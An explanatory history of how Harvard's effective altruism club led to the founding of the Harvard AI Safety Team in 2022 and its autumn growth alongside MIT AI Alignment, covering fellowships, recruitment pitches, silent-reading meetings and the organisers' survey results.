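# How the Harvard AI Safety Team grew out of Harvard College Effective Altruism

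## Harvard College Effective Altruism before 2022

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), is a student club that Harvard undergraduates started in spring 2022 to draw other students into research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Its founders had ties to Harvard College Effective Altruism (HCEA), a club that had by then spent about ten years introducing undergraduates to a much wider range of ideas about doing good. HCEA is now called Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism (HUEA).

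Most of the evidence on HCEA's first decade comes from the students who ran it. They wrote about it on personal blogs and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, often to help students elsewhere start their own groups. The Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, also covered the group occasionally.

### The ideas behind the group

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good, and then act on them. Many came to it through a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. In his Crimson op-ed *How Philosophy Made My Life Awesome* (2013), Ben Kuhn retold the version he had heard in high school. Anyone walking past a pond would save a drowning child, even at the cost of a new $500 suit. Singer argued that if a $500 donation can save a child's life in Africa, distance is a poor reason to keep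 the money.

The next step in the argument is that charities achieve very different amounts with the same money. When Kuhn, in *Things I learned from Toby Ord*, blogged about a talk on foreign aid, a reader added some figures from the Disease Control Priorities Project, which compares the value for money of medical treatments. Preventing malaria cost $5 to $15 for each year of healthy life gained, and treating osteoporosis cost $34,000 or more. (The two figures rest on slightly different measures of a healthy year, as the reader noted, but the gap is more than a thousandfold.)

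To choose between whole problems, such as malaria and factory farming, effective altruists use a three-part test. HUEA describes the aim as finding paths to impact that are "large in scale, tractable, and neglected". Scale is the size of the problem, tractability is how much good a given effort does, and neglectedness is how few people already work on it. One of the readings for HCEA's newcomers expressed the test as a product of derivatives, according to Scott and Wall-Feng, in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a long Crimson article from 2023. The usual form of that product is:

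good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness, and the intermediate units cancel. Neglectedness is the least intuitive. An extra $10,000 adds 1% to a field that spends $1 million but only 0.001% to one that spends $1 billion, so it can do more good on an obscure problem than on a famous one of the same size. Because the factors multiply, a very low score on one can give a problem a low overall score even if it does well on the other two.

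Longtermism is the view that future people deserve the same moral consideration as people alive today. Since future people could vastly outnumber present ones, longtermists give great weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Some came to think that advanced AI was the largest such risk. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and alignment is the part that tries to make those systems pursue what their developers intend.

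### From Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy to HCEA

The undergraduate group was originally called Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy. In an interview with Pablo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn recalled finding it in the spring of his first year, which was probably 2012 because he was in the class of 2015. He had met Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a couple who in 2012 lived on $11,000 and gave away $50,000, at local meetups for readers of Less Wrong, a website about rational thinking. They put him in touch with the students who ran the group. Almost all of those students left after that spring, and Kuhn became president.

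That fits *The New Social Movement of our Generation*, a 2015 Harvard Political Review article by an HCEA organiser, which says the group began in 2012 with occasional meet-ups and little else. The phrase "Since 2014" on HUEA's website refers to how long a "theory of change" has guided the group, so the group could have started earlier. Kuhn was still using the old name in October 2013 but had switched to Harvard Effective Altruism by the time he wrote up his experience in 2014, so 2014 may be when the club took its present form.

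The group nearly failed at first. Three hours of pitching at its first student activities fair brought in one person who came to more than one meeting. In his notes for other organisers, Kuhn blamed this on his own embarrassment. He gave most of the credit for the recovery to a second student, John Sturm, who took on half the work and kept going when Kuhn lost heart. They sent cold emails to well-known people, about 20% of whom gave a talk. In one year they hosted more than ten speakers, including Singer and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk. By Kuhn's count, the group grew from one member to a board of ten, with scores more regularly attending talks.

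In *Student group notes #6*, Kuhn wrote that the philanthropy fellowship "really got our membership going". Students applied, had a short interview and promised to attend a term of events. The talks were open to everyone, but only fellows could have dinner with the speakers. At the end the fellows ran a fundraiser, and an anonymous donor matched what they raised. The organisers turned away only a couple of applicants, but they kept the application anyway. Kuhn's theory, based on only one group, was that people value what seems hard to get into. Within a couple of years the fellowship had become selective, with 67 applicants for 24 places in spring 2015, according to the Harvard Political Review article.

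The same article, an enthusiastic piece by someone with a stake in the club, describes a lecture by Singer that drew over 1,500 RSVPs and needed a second hall. Attendance clearly depended on the speaker. When Elie Hassenfeld, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, spoke for HCEA in December 2015, The Harvard Crimson (2015) reported "a small audience".

HCEA was one of several EA groups at Harvard. In *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*, Cullen O'Keefe set out plans for a university-wide group that covered every Harvard school except the College. Graduate students in the arts and sciences had their own group, Harvard Graduate School of Art & Sciences Effective Altruism. "Harvard EA" can mean any of these groups, but in most of the writing about student life it means the undergraduate one.

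### The Arete Fellowship

By spring 2018, according to Stephen Casper (scasper on the forum), HCEA's fellowship had no central organisation and no good set of materials. The board put Casper in charge that summer, and he archived the old resources, wrote new ones from scratch and renamed the programme Arete, after a Greek word for excellence and virtue.

The new Arete Fellowship was a nine-week discussion course. Each week the fellows did about an hour of reading, filled in a short online form and met for an hour-long discussion over dinner. They also had socials and one-on-one conversations, wrote a blog post and played a giving game, in which players decide which charity receives a small sum. Discussion leaders only had to be generally familiar with EA and willing to learn the curriculum.

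In 2018–19, its first year, the course had 45 fellows. 43 finished, a high rate for a course that earned no credit, and roughly half stayed involved in the club afterwards, "with varying degrees of activity". The share who stayed is harder to interpret, because it includes occasional visitors and because students who apply for nine weeks of reading about altruism are likely to be interested already. Still, that was around twenty people in a year, and Casper called the fellowship the main way the club gained members.

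Within two semesters, groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford, the University of Houston, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Minerva had adopted the Harvard curriculum, and at least seven more in the United States and Canada planned to start in autumn 2019. At Brown University, two students turned it into a proposal for a semester-long accredited course, and Whitaker posted the full schedule in *A semester long course in EA*. The course covered the principles and tools of EA, moral psychology, hard questions, careers, the nature of suffering, human suffering, animal suffering and economic progress before existential risk, which had one session. Brown's organisers had reworked the material, so the proportions at Harvard may have differed, but a student who took a course like this would have met AI as one topic among many.

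The fellowship was also broad in that its leaders taught a method and let fellows choose their own causes. Scott and Wall-Feng sat in on a session in 2023, by which time the course had shrunk to seven weeks. The leaders asked which of GiveWell's top four charities each fellow would support, and nobody announced a right answer. One fellow picked the fourth, which pays caregivers in Nigeria to have babies vaccinated. Another wondered whether growing vegetables rich in vitamin A would be better than handing out supplements. At the end of the course, each fellow got a $10 gift card to give to a charity of their choice.

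In the same year that Casper rebuilt the fellowship, O'Keefe wanted the university-wide group to concentrate on "Core EAs", people who would give EA considerations at least 80% of the weight in choosing a career, rather than on reaching many students. He reasoned that EA organisations lacked talent more than money, and that a few people might do many times more good than the average. He also wanted the group to take a longtermist approach, without dropping other causes. Holly Elmore, who commented on a draft, replied that the plan "seems to make EA into a secret society". She thought both Harvard groups had been strongest when they ran plenty of public events. O'Keefe largely agreed that such events were valuable but kept his priorities. The disagreement was partly one of emphasis, since Casper too described Arete as the top of a funnel, from which a few students would go on to deeper involvement.

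### AI in the programme

AI was among HCEA's concerns from early on. The Harvard Political Review article named global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk as the movement's three causes, and put "unfriendly artificial intelligence" first among the existential risks, ahead of pandemics and nuclear war. Aleš Flidr, who followed Kuhn as co-president, mentioned that HCEA's organisers volunteered for the Future of Life Institute, a Boston-area organisation founded in 2014 to reduce existential risks.

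Kuhn's group once used its giving games to test how newcomers responded to different kinds of charity. Some passers-by chose between three global poverty charities, while others chose between one poverty charity, one "meta" charity (one that supports charitable work in general) and one working on existential risk. The second group were significantly less likely to leave an email address, and Kuhn concluded that speculative charities may put people off. The design can't separate the effect of the existential-risk charity from that of the meta charity, but the result gave organisers some reason to introduce newcomers to global poverty causes, such as malaria, first.

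Toby Ord's dealings with the group illustrate its shift in emphasis from foreign aid toward existential risk. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. In March 2013 he spoke to Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy about whether foreign aid works, according to a notice on the Petrie-Flom Center's *Harvard HIP (High Impact Philanthropy)* page. In 2020 he published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and Harvard students were soon reading it together.

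Ord argues in the book that humanity entered a new and dangerous period when it built nuclear weapons, because it gained the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to avoid doing so. Engineered pandemics and unaligned AI have since added to the danger. If people get through this period, their descendants could flourish for millions of generations, so Ord thinks reducing the risk should be a major global priority. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6, according to a review quoted in *Book discussion The Precipice*. Scott and Wall-Feng give his figure for unaligned AI alone as 1 in 10, higher than for any other source of risk. They describe it as a risk of extinction, though Ord's category also includes outcomes that people survive but never recover from. These numbers are his own considered judgements, and nobody could derive them from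 past frequencies. Taken at face value, they imply that AI accounts for more than half of the total risk.

The Precipice Fellowship that Harvard Effective Altruism built around the book lasted seven weeks, like the later version of Arete, with weekly two-hour meetings. Fellows spent the first hour reading and had nothing to prepare. The group was still advertising the fellowship in autumn 2023 with a text that called the 2020 book "recently-released", so the programme may well date from soon after publication. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, the post that introduced HAIST to the wider movement, gives firmer evidence that such reading came before the AI safety club. Organisers had first spent a full semester, most likely autumn 2021, handing out copies of *The Precipice*, running reading groups and holding weekly dinners, and HAIST found many of its first members that way.

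The other AI programme was a series of talks on alignment in spring 2022. The forum page of Harvard Effective Altruism lists two of them, on 28 April and 5 May, without a year. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the main funder of both Harvard clubs, writes that he spoke in the group's lecture series in March 2022, and the announcement gives the opening date as Thursday 3 March, which fits that year's calendar. HAIST was founded the same spring, so only the reading groups and dinners clearly came before it.

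According to that announcement, *New Speaker Series on AI Alignment Starting March 3*, the organisers felt that EA groups had done plenty to spread the philosophical arguments about AI but too little to explain the technical work. They hoped to reach effective altruists and "promising non-EAs", such as top students in philosophy, mathematics, physics and computer science. This audience was narrower than Arete's, and students did not need to be interested in EA. They could attend at Harvard or MIT, with dinner, or watch online.

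A commenter on the announcement argued that the seven scheduled talks did not match the aim. Only two were clearly about technical alignment research. Paul Christiano's was on how to get an AI system to report what it actually knows, and the one by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT was on what goes wrong when a system pursues an imperfect stand-in for its designers' goal. Four others, including Carlsmith's, were about why AI safety matters or how soon it might matter, and the last had no topic yet. Almost half the speakers came from Open Philanthropy, which at the time employed few if any technical alignment researchers. Judging by the titles, the commenter had a point, since a student who already accepted the case for AI safety and wanted to start on the research would have found little of it in the series.

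## The founding of the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022

Xander Davies, a third-year computer science student, announced HAIST on the EA Forum on 30 June 2022. He wrote that he had helped start the club three months earlier, so it probably first met around the end of March, and that it already had more than 15 active members. His post is the fullest account of the founding, but he had reasons to show the club at its best, since he wrote it partly to get students at other universities to start similar clubs and partly to find researchers to advise HAIST's projects in the autumn. He did also discuss how the club might do harm.

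### Who started it

Scott and Wall-Feng name two founders, Davies and Fiona Pollack. In a news story about the club, The Harvard Crimson gave the title "Director and Founder" to Davies alone, and MATS, in its profile *Xander Davies*, likewise credits him with having "founded and led" it. (MATS trains AI safety researchers. Davies went on to lead a team at the UK AI Security Institute that attacks the safeguards of advanced AI models to find their weaknesses.)

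Davies claimed less for himself, writing that he "helped start" the club and that it would not have happened without Pollack, Trevor Levin and "Nikola". The last is almost certainly Nikola Jurkovic, who later became president of HCEA. Davies did not explain what each of them did. Pollack and Jurkovic are both in the class of 2025, so they were in their first year at Harvard. Jurkovic did not yet run HCEA, as Marka Ellertson was still its president that September. The simplest reading is that Davies led, with Pollack as his closest partner and two others whose help he thought essential.

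Davies told the Crimson that he had started doing machine learning research and had then come across arguments that increasingly powerful AI systems might seriously endanger humanity. He wanted HAIST to be the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested in AI safety.

### Invitations and the entry bar

HAIST recruited its first members by invitation. After a semester of dinners and reading groups on existential risk, the organisers knew which students cared about AI. They emailed and followed up with each one individually, and nearly all of them joined. Most had read *The Precipice*, finished the Arete Fellowship or taken part in AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading-group curriculum on alignment. Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote the first version of the curriculum in 2021. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle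 most of the intellectual work people do.

To join, a student had to be considering a career in alignment, which Davies called a rough filter. Members arrived knowing very different amounts, but he didn't mind because the filter meant they all took the topic seriously. He advised other clubs to set a similar bar even if it left them with about five people. In an earlier forum comment, writing as Xander123, he had described the club more strictly, as being for people "already planning" to go into alignment. The looser wording is probably closer to how he chose the first members, since some of the students he was inviting had prepared mainly by reading a book about existential risk.

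Davies reported that nearly all the members were seriously considering careers in AI safety. HAIST only admitted people who were considering such careers, so this mostly confirms that it selected the members it intended to. Attendance is better evidence of the club's success. Within a few months, 15 or more students were taking an active part in a two-hour weekly meeting about technical papers.

### Monday evenings

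The meetings ran from 5:30 to 7:30 on Mondays, with dinner, and nobody had to prepare. The organisers picked about an hour's worth of research papers and forum posts, which everyone read silently in the room, usually alternating with discussion or a lecture. Davies estimated in the announcement that reading took up about half of each meeting, though in an earlier comment as Xander123 he had said "often over half".

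His reasons were mostly practical. Students could come without preparing, discussions went better because everyone had just read the same thing, and meetings took little planning. He also thought it felt good to sit in a room full of people quietly reading about alignment. He printed most of the readings because he thought some people learn better from paper but wouldn't print them themselves, and he kept other readings on hand for anyone who had already read that week's choice.

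The first term's readings included:

- overviews of the current approaches to alignment
- work on the interpretability of transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, in which researchers try to work out what a model's internal parts compute (with talks from the AI company Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research)
- Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it actually knows (with a talk from the Alignment Research Center)
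- GridWorlds, a set of very simple simulated environments for testing whether a learning system behaves safely

Davies didn't intend the list as a curriculum. He thought the content probably mattered less than members being together and learning something. But he thought the format needed leaders and a few core members who already knew about as much as AGISF teaches, because somebody had to choose good papers. Guest lectures were enjoyable but optional, and much of their value came from showing newer members that safety researchers "are, in fact, real".

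It is hard to tell how much of the club's success came from the silent reading, because the club combined it with other practices and nobody varied them one at a time. Davies gave a fair amount of the credit to small things, such as messaging most members before most meetings, asking people to tell him if they would be away, making slides, booking a fancy room and checking that the food was good. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, the organisers' later account of how they fitted Ngo's curriculum to the same format, also lists smooth operations, good discussion leaders, a high admissions bar and printed readings among the things that seemed important at HAIST.

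The format has lasted. MIT AI Alignment, the corresponding club at MIT, assigns no work outside the weekly meetings of its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) course, and groups in the AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* meet for two hours with lunch or dinner.

### Reasons for a separate club

Harvard students could already learn about AI risk through EA programmes. Davies thought a club for AI safety alone would have a more focused mission, a different pitch and a "bigger tent" for people with different motives. He did not argue for these advantages, but other organisers soon had some experience to test them against.

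Kuhan Jeyapragasan had run Stanford's EA group before he helped to set up MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) and to run HAIST's programmes. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" means community building), Jeyapragasan (2023) argued for putting more resources into AI safety groups. The same day, in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?*, Jessica McCurdy (2023) gave organisers reasons to stay with EA groups. Both wrote for people who already thought AI might be the most important problem.

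HAIST's focused mission allowed it to plan its first autumn in detail. Davies wanted an introductory course, training in machine learning engineering, and research projects for one to three students, advised by PhD students. He drew these as a funnel with working safety researchers at the end, and he aimed each part at particular research roles because roles differ in the skills and credentials they require. An EA club would struggle to plan in this much detail for every cause it covers. Jeyapragasan also found that graduate students and professors engaged much more with AI safety groups than with EA groups, which he attributed to the safety groups' focus on the subject itself.

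McCurdy replied that the successful AI safety groups were only about a year old and were at top universities, with unusually talented organisers and a lot of money, so they might not last or work elsewhere. She also wanted EA groups to survive in case some other problem turned out to matter more. That is a good argument against converting an EA club into an AI safety club, but it has less force at Harvard, where students kept the EA club and added a separate one for AI safety.

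The "bigger tent" is harder to find in the early record. HAIST drew its first members largely from people who had read Ord's book or taken an EA course, so if anything it began as a smaller group within the existing EA community. The Crimson's story identified Stephen Casper, who had rebuilt the Arete Fellowship in 2018, as a HAIST member and, by then, a graduate student at MIT.

Jeyapragasan believed that many, perhaps most, of the people working full-time on existential risk from AI were not motivated mainly by concern for all people, present and future. If so, a club that appeals only to altruists will miss many good researchers. But he also had the impression, with low confidence, that the students who got most involved in AI safety groups were asking how they could reduce existential risk as much as possible, rather than which problem was most stimulating. He also worried that people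 without strong ethical commitments might be less likely to change their careers in the long run.

The different pitch has the most evidence behind it. Davies wanted students to see AI safety as one of the most interesting problems as well as one of the most important. He also thought that doing research made for a healthier club, because members would be working to prevent the scary things they talked about. Jeyapragasan reported that AI safety programmes at MIT later drew about five times as many applications as EA programmes for similar outreach, and he thought the ratio at Harvard was only slightly lower. In *Branding AI Safety Groups*, Agustín Covarrubias (2024) also pointed to a big jump in applications when groups switched from EA to AI safety branding. When a reader asked for data, he answered that most of his advice was based on organisers' anecdotes and marketing know-how, and that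 groups had a poor record of collecting data.

### Would it have worked without EA?

A commenter on Davies's announcement asked how HAIST would have gone without the earlier outreach, but nobody replied. The commenter had once advocated asking students "isn't this actually just an interesting problem?" but had become unsure whether that approach worked. The commenter wrote that it seemed to have worked at HAIST, though maybe because the standard outreach came first.

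Three minutes after Davies's announcement went up, according to the times in EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, a user called mic posted a general case for AI safety clubs at universities. The post included results from an AGISF course that mic's EA group at Georgia Tech had run from February to April 2022. About 30 of the 33 participants had no earlier contact with the group, which was less than a year old. About 15 now planned to work in AI safety.

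The organisers had advertised heavily on university mailing lists, stressed recent research in deep learning and interpretability, and given a free book to everyone who filled in a one-minute form. So a technical pitch could fill a course with newcomers without a semester of dinners beforehand. The comparison is limited because some of the students already knew about AI safety from YouTube or elsewhere, and mic did not report how many had planned to work in the field before they started. The course also differed from HAIST's meetings, since it took beginners and set 2.5 hours of reading and exercises a week. The course's success suggests HAIST could have found members without the EA programmes, though perhaps not members ready to discuss research papers from the first week.

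Georgia Tech is weaker evidence for a separate club because an EA group ran the course. Covarrubias described the opposite outcome in an example loosely based on real groups. In it, a large city EA group started an AI safety subgroup and advertised a technical course, but the few people who applied were all existing members. He thought this happened because nothing in the advertising appealed to a technical audience, not because EA was involved.

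That fits a footnote in which mic wrote that an AI safety club may be better for marketing, because "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to AI to the average computer science student, "but I don't think it matters that much overall". Most of the 16 groups that mic knew to be running substantial AI safety activities were EA groups. One was EA at Harvard, which was looking for another full-time organiser to work on AI safety even after HAIST had started. These cases suggest that the activities offered to students mattered more than which club ran them.

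### Objections

HAIST's website and meetings were, as Davies put it, "intentionally heavy on research and light on general discussion of existential risk". Some people in the movement disliked this approach. They thought that organisers who believe AI could cause a catastrophe should tell newcomers so, give their reasons, however odd these sound, and find out where the newcomers disagree. Otherwise, a student who joins for the interesting mathematics might take months to learn what the organisers actually think. There were some grounds for this worry, since mic, in a post making the case for clubs, advised leaving "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" out of publicity to look more mainstream.

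HAIST's organisers replied in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) that it was important for members to think about what advanced AI could do to humanity, and that the programmes and social events covered this. Covarrubias likewise said that branding means communicating clearly and should never involve hiding a group's intentions.

The objection hardly applies to HAIST's first members, many of whom had come to the group through a book about existential risk. It matters more for students who later answered a technical advertisement, although Davies was open about the danger with the student newspaper. The club has since changed its emphasis. The AI Safety Student Team's home page now opens with "catastrophic risks from advanced AI", and its *Our Mission* statement begins with reducing those risks.

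A more serious objection is that a club like HAIST may speed up the work its members worry about. Students who learn machine learning there could go into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Davies himself acknowledged that HAIST might introduce AI to people who later helped build harmful systems, and that it might draw more attention to AGI at Harvard, with effects he couldn't predict. His main precaution was to reserve the engineering training for students who had finished a course at the level of AGISF and so would have discussed the risks.

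One of the organisers explained the reasoning in a comment on the December update. Any advertisement for an AI programme attracts people who are excited about AI but care little about safety, and many applicants to the club's research programme had been like that. AGISF spends its first few weeks on safety, so these students can lose interest and leave before the technical part. Those who stay might be persuaded that safety matters, which is a gain if they would otherwise have worked on capabilities. But the same update reported that students liked the technical material best and that many had dropped out before reaching it. The organisers therefore planned to move it earlier, which would make the course more appealing but less likely to screen out students who care little about safety.

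Nobody knows how many students end up working on safety and how many on capabilities. Jeyapragasan's intuition was that a club could add more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher and still do good, because so many people were already working on capabilities. In the comments on his post, one person guessed that the real ratio was one capabilities researcher for every 10 to 50 safety researchers, and another thought even one for every ten was too optimistic. In September 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters pointed out on the EA Forum that no one had yet run a study that would show whether AI safety talent programmes work.

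Several of the same commenters did know people who had gone through earlier AI safety programmes and then taken capabilities jobs, or who were applying for both safety and capabilities jobs. Some of these people had been unable to find safety work. An entry bar or a safety-first syllabus does little to prevent this, because they had already shown they cared about the problem.

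## Growth with MIT and the December 2022 update

In autumn 2022, HAIST grew alongside MAIA, its new counterpart at MIT. The two clubs shared organisers, ran several programmes jointly and reported on the semester together.

### MAIA's beginnings

According to MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA*, the club began in 2022 and is for "people worried about human extinction due to AI". Some MIT students had first got involved through Harvard. Davies had presented HAIST as a group for Harvard undergraduates, but the organisers later described its original reading group as having about 15 Harvard and MIT students.

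MAIA also had ties to EA. Jeyapragasan had been an EA organiser at Stanford, and Effective Altruism MIT hosted an "AI Safety Talks" event on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which neural networks improve with size and more training data. The event was listed for 17 March, with no year given. In 2022 that date fell on a Thursday, the weekday on which Harvard held its alignment talks that spring, so this may have been one of them. The EA Forum's directory of groups also includes MIT AI Alignment, with the label "Cause Area". MAIA's organisers left no account of its first members as full as the one Davies wrote for HAIST, so it is unclear whether MAIA relied on MIT's EA group as heavily as HAIST relied on Harvard's EA programmes.

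### Three months of growth

Eight organisers described the semester in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, posted around the start of December 2022. *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary 28th Nov 4th Dec 22* (2022) lists them as Davies, Sam Marks, Naomi Bashkansky, Oam Patel and four who posted as kaivu, TJL, eleni and maxnadeau. They were writing for other AI safety clubs and also wanted to attract mentors, visiting researchers and applicants. That gave them a reason to present their own clubs well, though they included a long list of mistakes.

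Three months earlier, there had been one reading group of about 15 people. The largest addition was an introductory AI safety course, which Marks organised. Over 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote, including undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and computer science. The clubs recruited all of them before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation. (The chatbot came out the same week as the update, and the weekly summary also covers a post on how users got round its safeguards on the first day.)

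A little under half of the students stayed in the AI course, while almost everyone finished the Arete Fellowship in its first year. But the AI course was almost three times as big, and many of its students came through mailing lists, so it probably had more people who were only curious.

The clubs also matched 20 undergraduate and graduate students with research mentors. Two AI governance groups started with 15 people and kept 14. In the comments, a Stanford organiser suspected that retention was high because the participants already cared about the subject. At MIT, about eight people regularly attended a reading group on the science of deep learning. The organisers had meant it to attract newcomers, but it worked better for keeping experienced members interested and giving them research ideas.

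Two retreats drew 85 different people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy. The organisers thought the retreats were unusually valuable because "multiple participants" at each said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. The organisers didn't say how many participants said this, or follow up for long enough to know whether those participants meant it. The Stanford organiser thought the events sounded more like "mini-conferences" and asked whether smaller, more selective ones would have helped people get to know each other better.

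The autumn differed somewhat from what Davies had planned in June. The introductory course took up most of the organisers' attention, mainly because it drew more strong applicants than they had expected. The research programme started only in late October. They postponed the engineering training until January, when they planned to run a bootcamp with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a new organisation that Davies, Jeyapragasan and two others had set up to support students in the area.

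### What the organisers thought worked

The organisers gave much of the credit to recruitment. They advertised on the course websites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes. They also asked well-connected students in those classes to recommend the programmes to friends, preferably by direct message. Many of these friends had met in problem-set groups, where students do homework together. Davies wrote most of the emails and adapted them to different audiences.

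As in the spring, the messages presented alignment first as an interesting technical problem and second as an important one. (MIT AI Alignment's official mission statement reverses this order, starting with "potentially-existential risks".) The organisers recommended this pitch to other clubs, but they didn't report trying a different one on similar students. Hearing from a friend may have mattered as much as the content of the message.

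HAIST's new office, which opened that autumn, was another success. Almost all HAIST meetings took place there, which made them easier to run and gave them a professional feel. Members also worked and socialised in the office, so students on the introductory course met people who already knew the field. The organisers introduced participants with strong interest and technical skill to professional researchers. Newer students often said that such conversations had been important in getting them more involved.

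All but one of the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic. Most were PhD students, and some were full-time researchers. The organisers thought this expertise improved the teaching and made the programme more credible, and that they had found such leaders partly because they confirmed most of them over the summer. Few student clubs could copy this, because Harvard and MIT have many suitable PhD students nearby and the programmes took a great deal of work. More than a dozen organisers each put in over ten hours a week, and several worked on the clubs almost full-time. In the update, the organisers warned that smaller groups would not have the same capacity. They thought it had been important even for their own groups to make one or two programmes very good before adding more.

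### What went wrong

The dropout rate was much higher at MIT than at Harvard. The organisers weren't sure why, but they suggested four possible reasons:

- MAIA had no office, so its meetings moved between classrooms
- its programmes started later in the semester
- fewer students took part with their friends
- MIT students may have disliked the reading-group format

The two clubs taught much the same course in the same semester, which makes the comparison useful. But they differed in all four ways at once, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The organisers planned to open a MAIA office in February 2023, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) records a grant that December towards MAIA's office space and running costs.

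The organisers also thought they had spent too much time on beginners. MAIA did not run advanced meetings until late in the term, which they believed kept it from forming the close community that HAIST had. HAIST's own members had little to do beyond the weekly meeting and the retreats. One of the organisers explained in the comments that most full members were too busy for the research programme and not experienced enough to lead a discussion group. Organisers sometimes did not know who was doing what, and some work got done twice.

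Another mistake was leaving the popular technical material until late in the course. Many students' favourite part, recent work on interpretability, came only in the seventh and eighth weeks. It included circuits (small parts of a network that carry out a recognisable computation), causal tracing (changing a network's internal activity to find which parts produce a given answer) and superposition (how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons). Other favourites were specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its objective but not the intention, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations.

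It is less certain that earlier interpretability lessons would have kept more students on the course. The students who praised those lessons had stayed long enough to attend them, and may have had more technical interests than those who left. The organisers' plan to teach the material earlier was a sensible guess, but a survey of the students who dropped out would have been a better guide.

### Reading in the meetings

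HAIST members had read papers silently in meetings since the spring, and in the autumn the organisers adapted the whole AGISF course to that format. Ngo's version had seven weekly meetings of an hour and a half, with reading at home. The new version had ten meetings of two hours and no homework. This nearly doubled the meeting time, from 10.5 hours to 20, but the extra time replaced reading that students were supposed to do on their own.

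As on HAIST's Monday evenings, students alternated between reading and discussion. The slower readers took about one and a half times as long as the faster ones, so the organisers printed extra readings for anyone who finished early. Leaders had to keep track of time, because a long discussion could use up the time for the next reading. Marks wrote them a guide with suggested timings, points to raise and readings to cut if they fell behind.

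The 13 groups met on different days, so the organisers could test the material as the week went on. If the early groups got little out of a reading, the organisers tried to find a clearer one before the later groups reached it. Sometimes they also gave groups different readings and compared the results.

They then revised the course for other clubs to use. The released version had eight meetings, one fewer than they had expected, and most of its readings took no more than 20 minutes. It left out projects, AI governance and inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what someone wants from their behavior. MIT AI Alignment's introductory course still runs for eight weeks, at two hours a week.

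Marks and Davies thought students understood more, had better discussions and were more energetic than in spring 2022, when HAIST ran an AGISF group with reading at home. This is fairly weak evidence for the format, because it was their impression and the two semesters also had different students and leaders.

EA organisers in Hungary had more mixed results when they tried reading in meetings with about 40 people on an introductory EA course, as part of their *Experiments in Local Community Building*. Students who read in meetings wanted to read at home and have more time to talk, while those assigned to read at home often hadn't done the reading and wanted to do it in meetings. The organiser who wrote up the trial came to prefer home reading for EA courses but still recommended reading technical material together, because people understand it better if they can discuss it straight away.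 That advice supports HAIST's choice to read in meetings, since its material was technical.

At Harvard, a small group had already tried a more extreme version over a weekend in June 2022. According to *We did AGISF's 8-week course in 3 days. Here's how it went*, three to six people skimmed seven weeks of readings and spent about twice as long discussing them. The five who finished were pleased, but everyone already knew something about AI safety, and the organisers worried that they would soon forget what they had learned. One organiser, who had run Harvard EA's introductory course, thought a weekend might suit Harvard students because they were "flakey" about longer commitments. If so, the AI course's dropout rate may have been due as much to its students as to its syllabus.

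### Survey results and dropout

The organisers released the adapted course along with the results of a survey of HAIST's reading groups. Participants rated the programme 8.6 out of 10. Their average answer to how far they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 before the course to 7.4 after it.

The second average is 2.7 points higher, but the two averages come from different sets of people. About 45% answered the first survey and about 65% the second, and around 40% dropped out in between. The organisers acknowledged that selection probably explained part of the change. Students already considering a career in AI safety had more reason to stay, so the average could have risen even if nobody changed their mind.

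A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the 60% who stayed had started with an average of 5.8 and the 40% who left had started with 3.0. The average for the whole group at the start would be:

(0.6 × 5.8) + (0.4 × 3.0) = 4.68, or about 4.7

If those who stayed finished at 7.4, their real rise was 1.6 points (7.4 − 5.8), and the other 1.1 points came from the less interested students leaving. The starting figures of 5.8 and 3.0 are invented because the organisers didn't publish separate averages for the two groups.

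Dropout probably doesn't account for the whole rise, though. If it did, the students who stayed would have averaged 7.4 at the start, and those who left would have averaged about 0.7, bringing the overall figure down to 4.7. That would be very low for people who had applied to a course on AI safety. The missing answers could also bias the result in either direction. For example, if only the keenest students filled in the first survey, the true starting average was lower than 4.7. The organisers could have avoided most of these problems by comparing each student's first and last answers.

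The 8.6 rating has a similar weakness. It most likely comes from students who finished the course, and those who disliked it had probably left by then.

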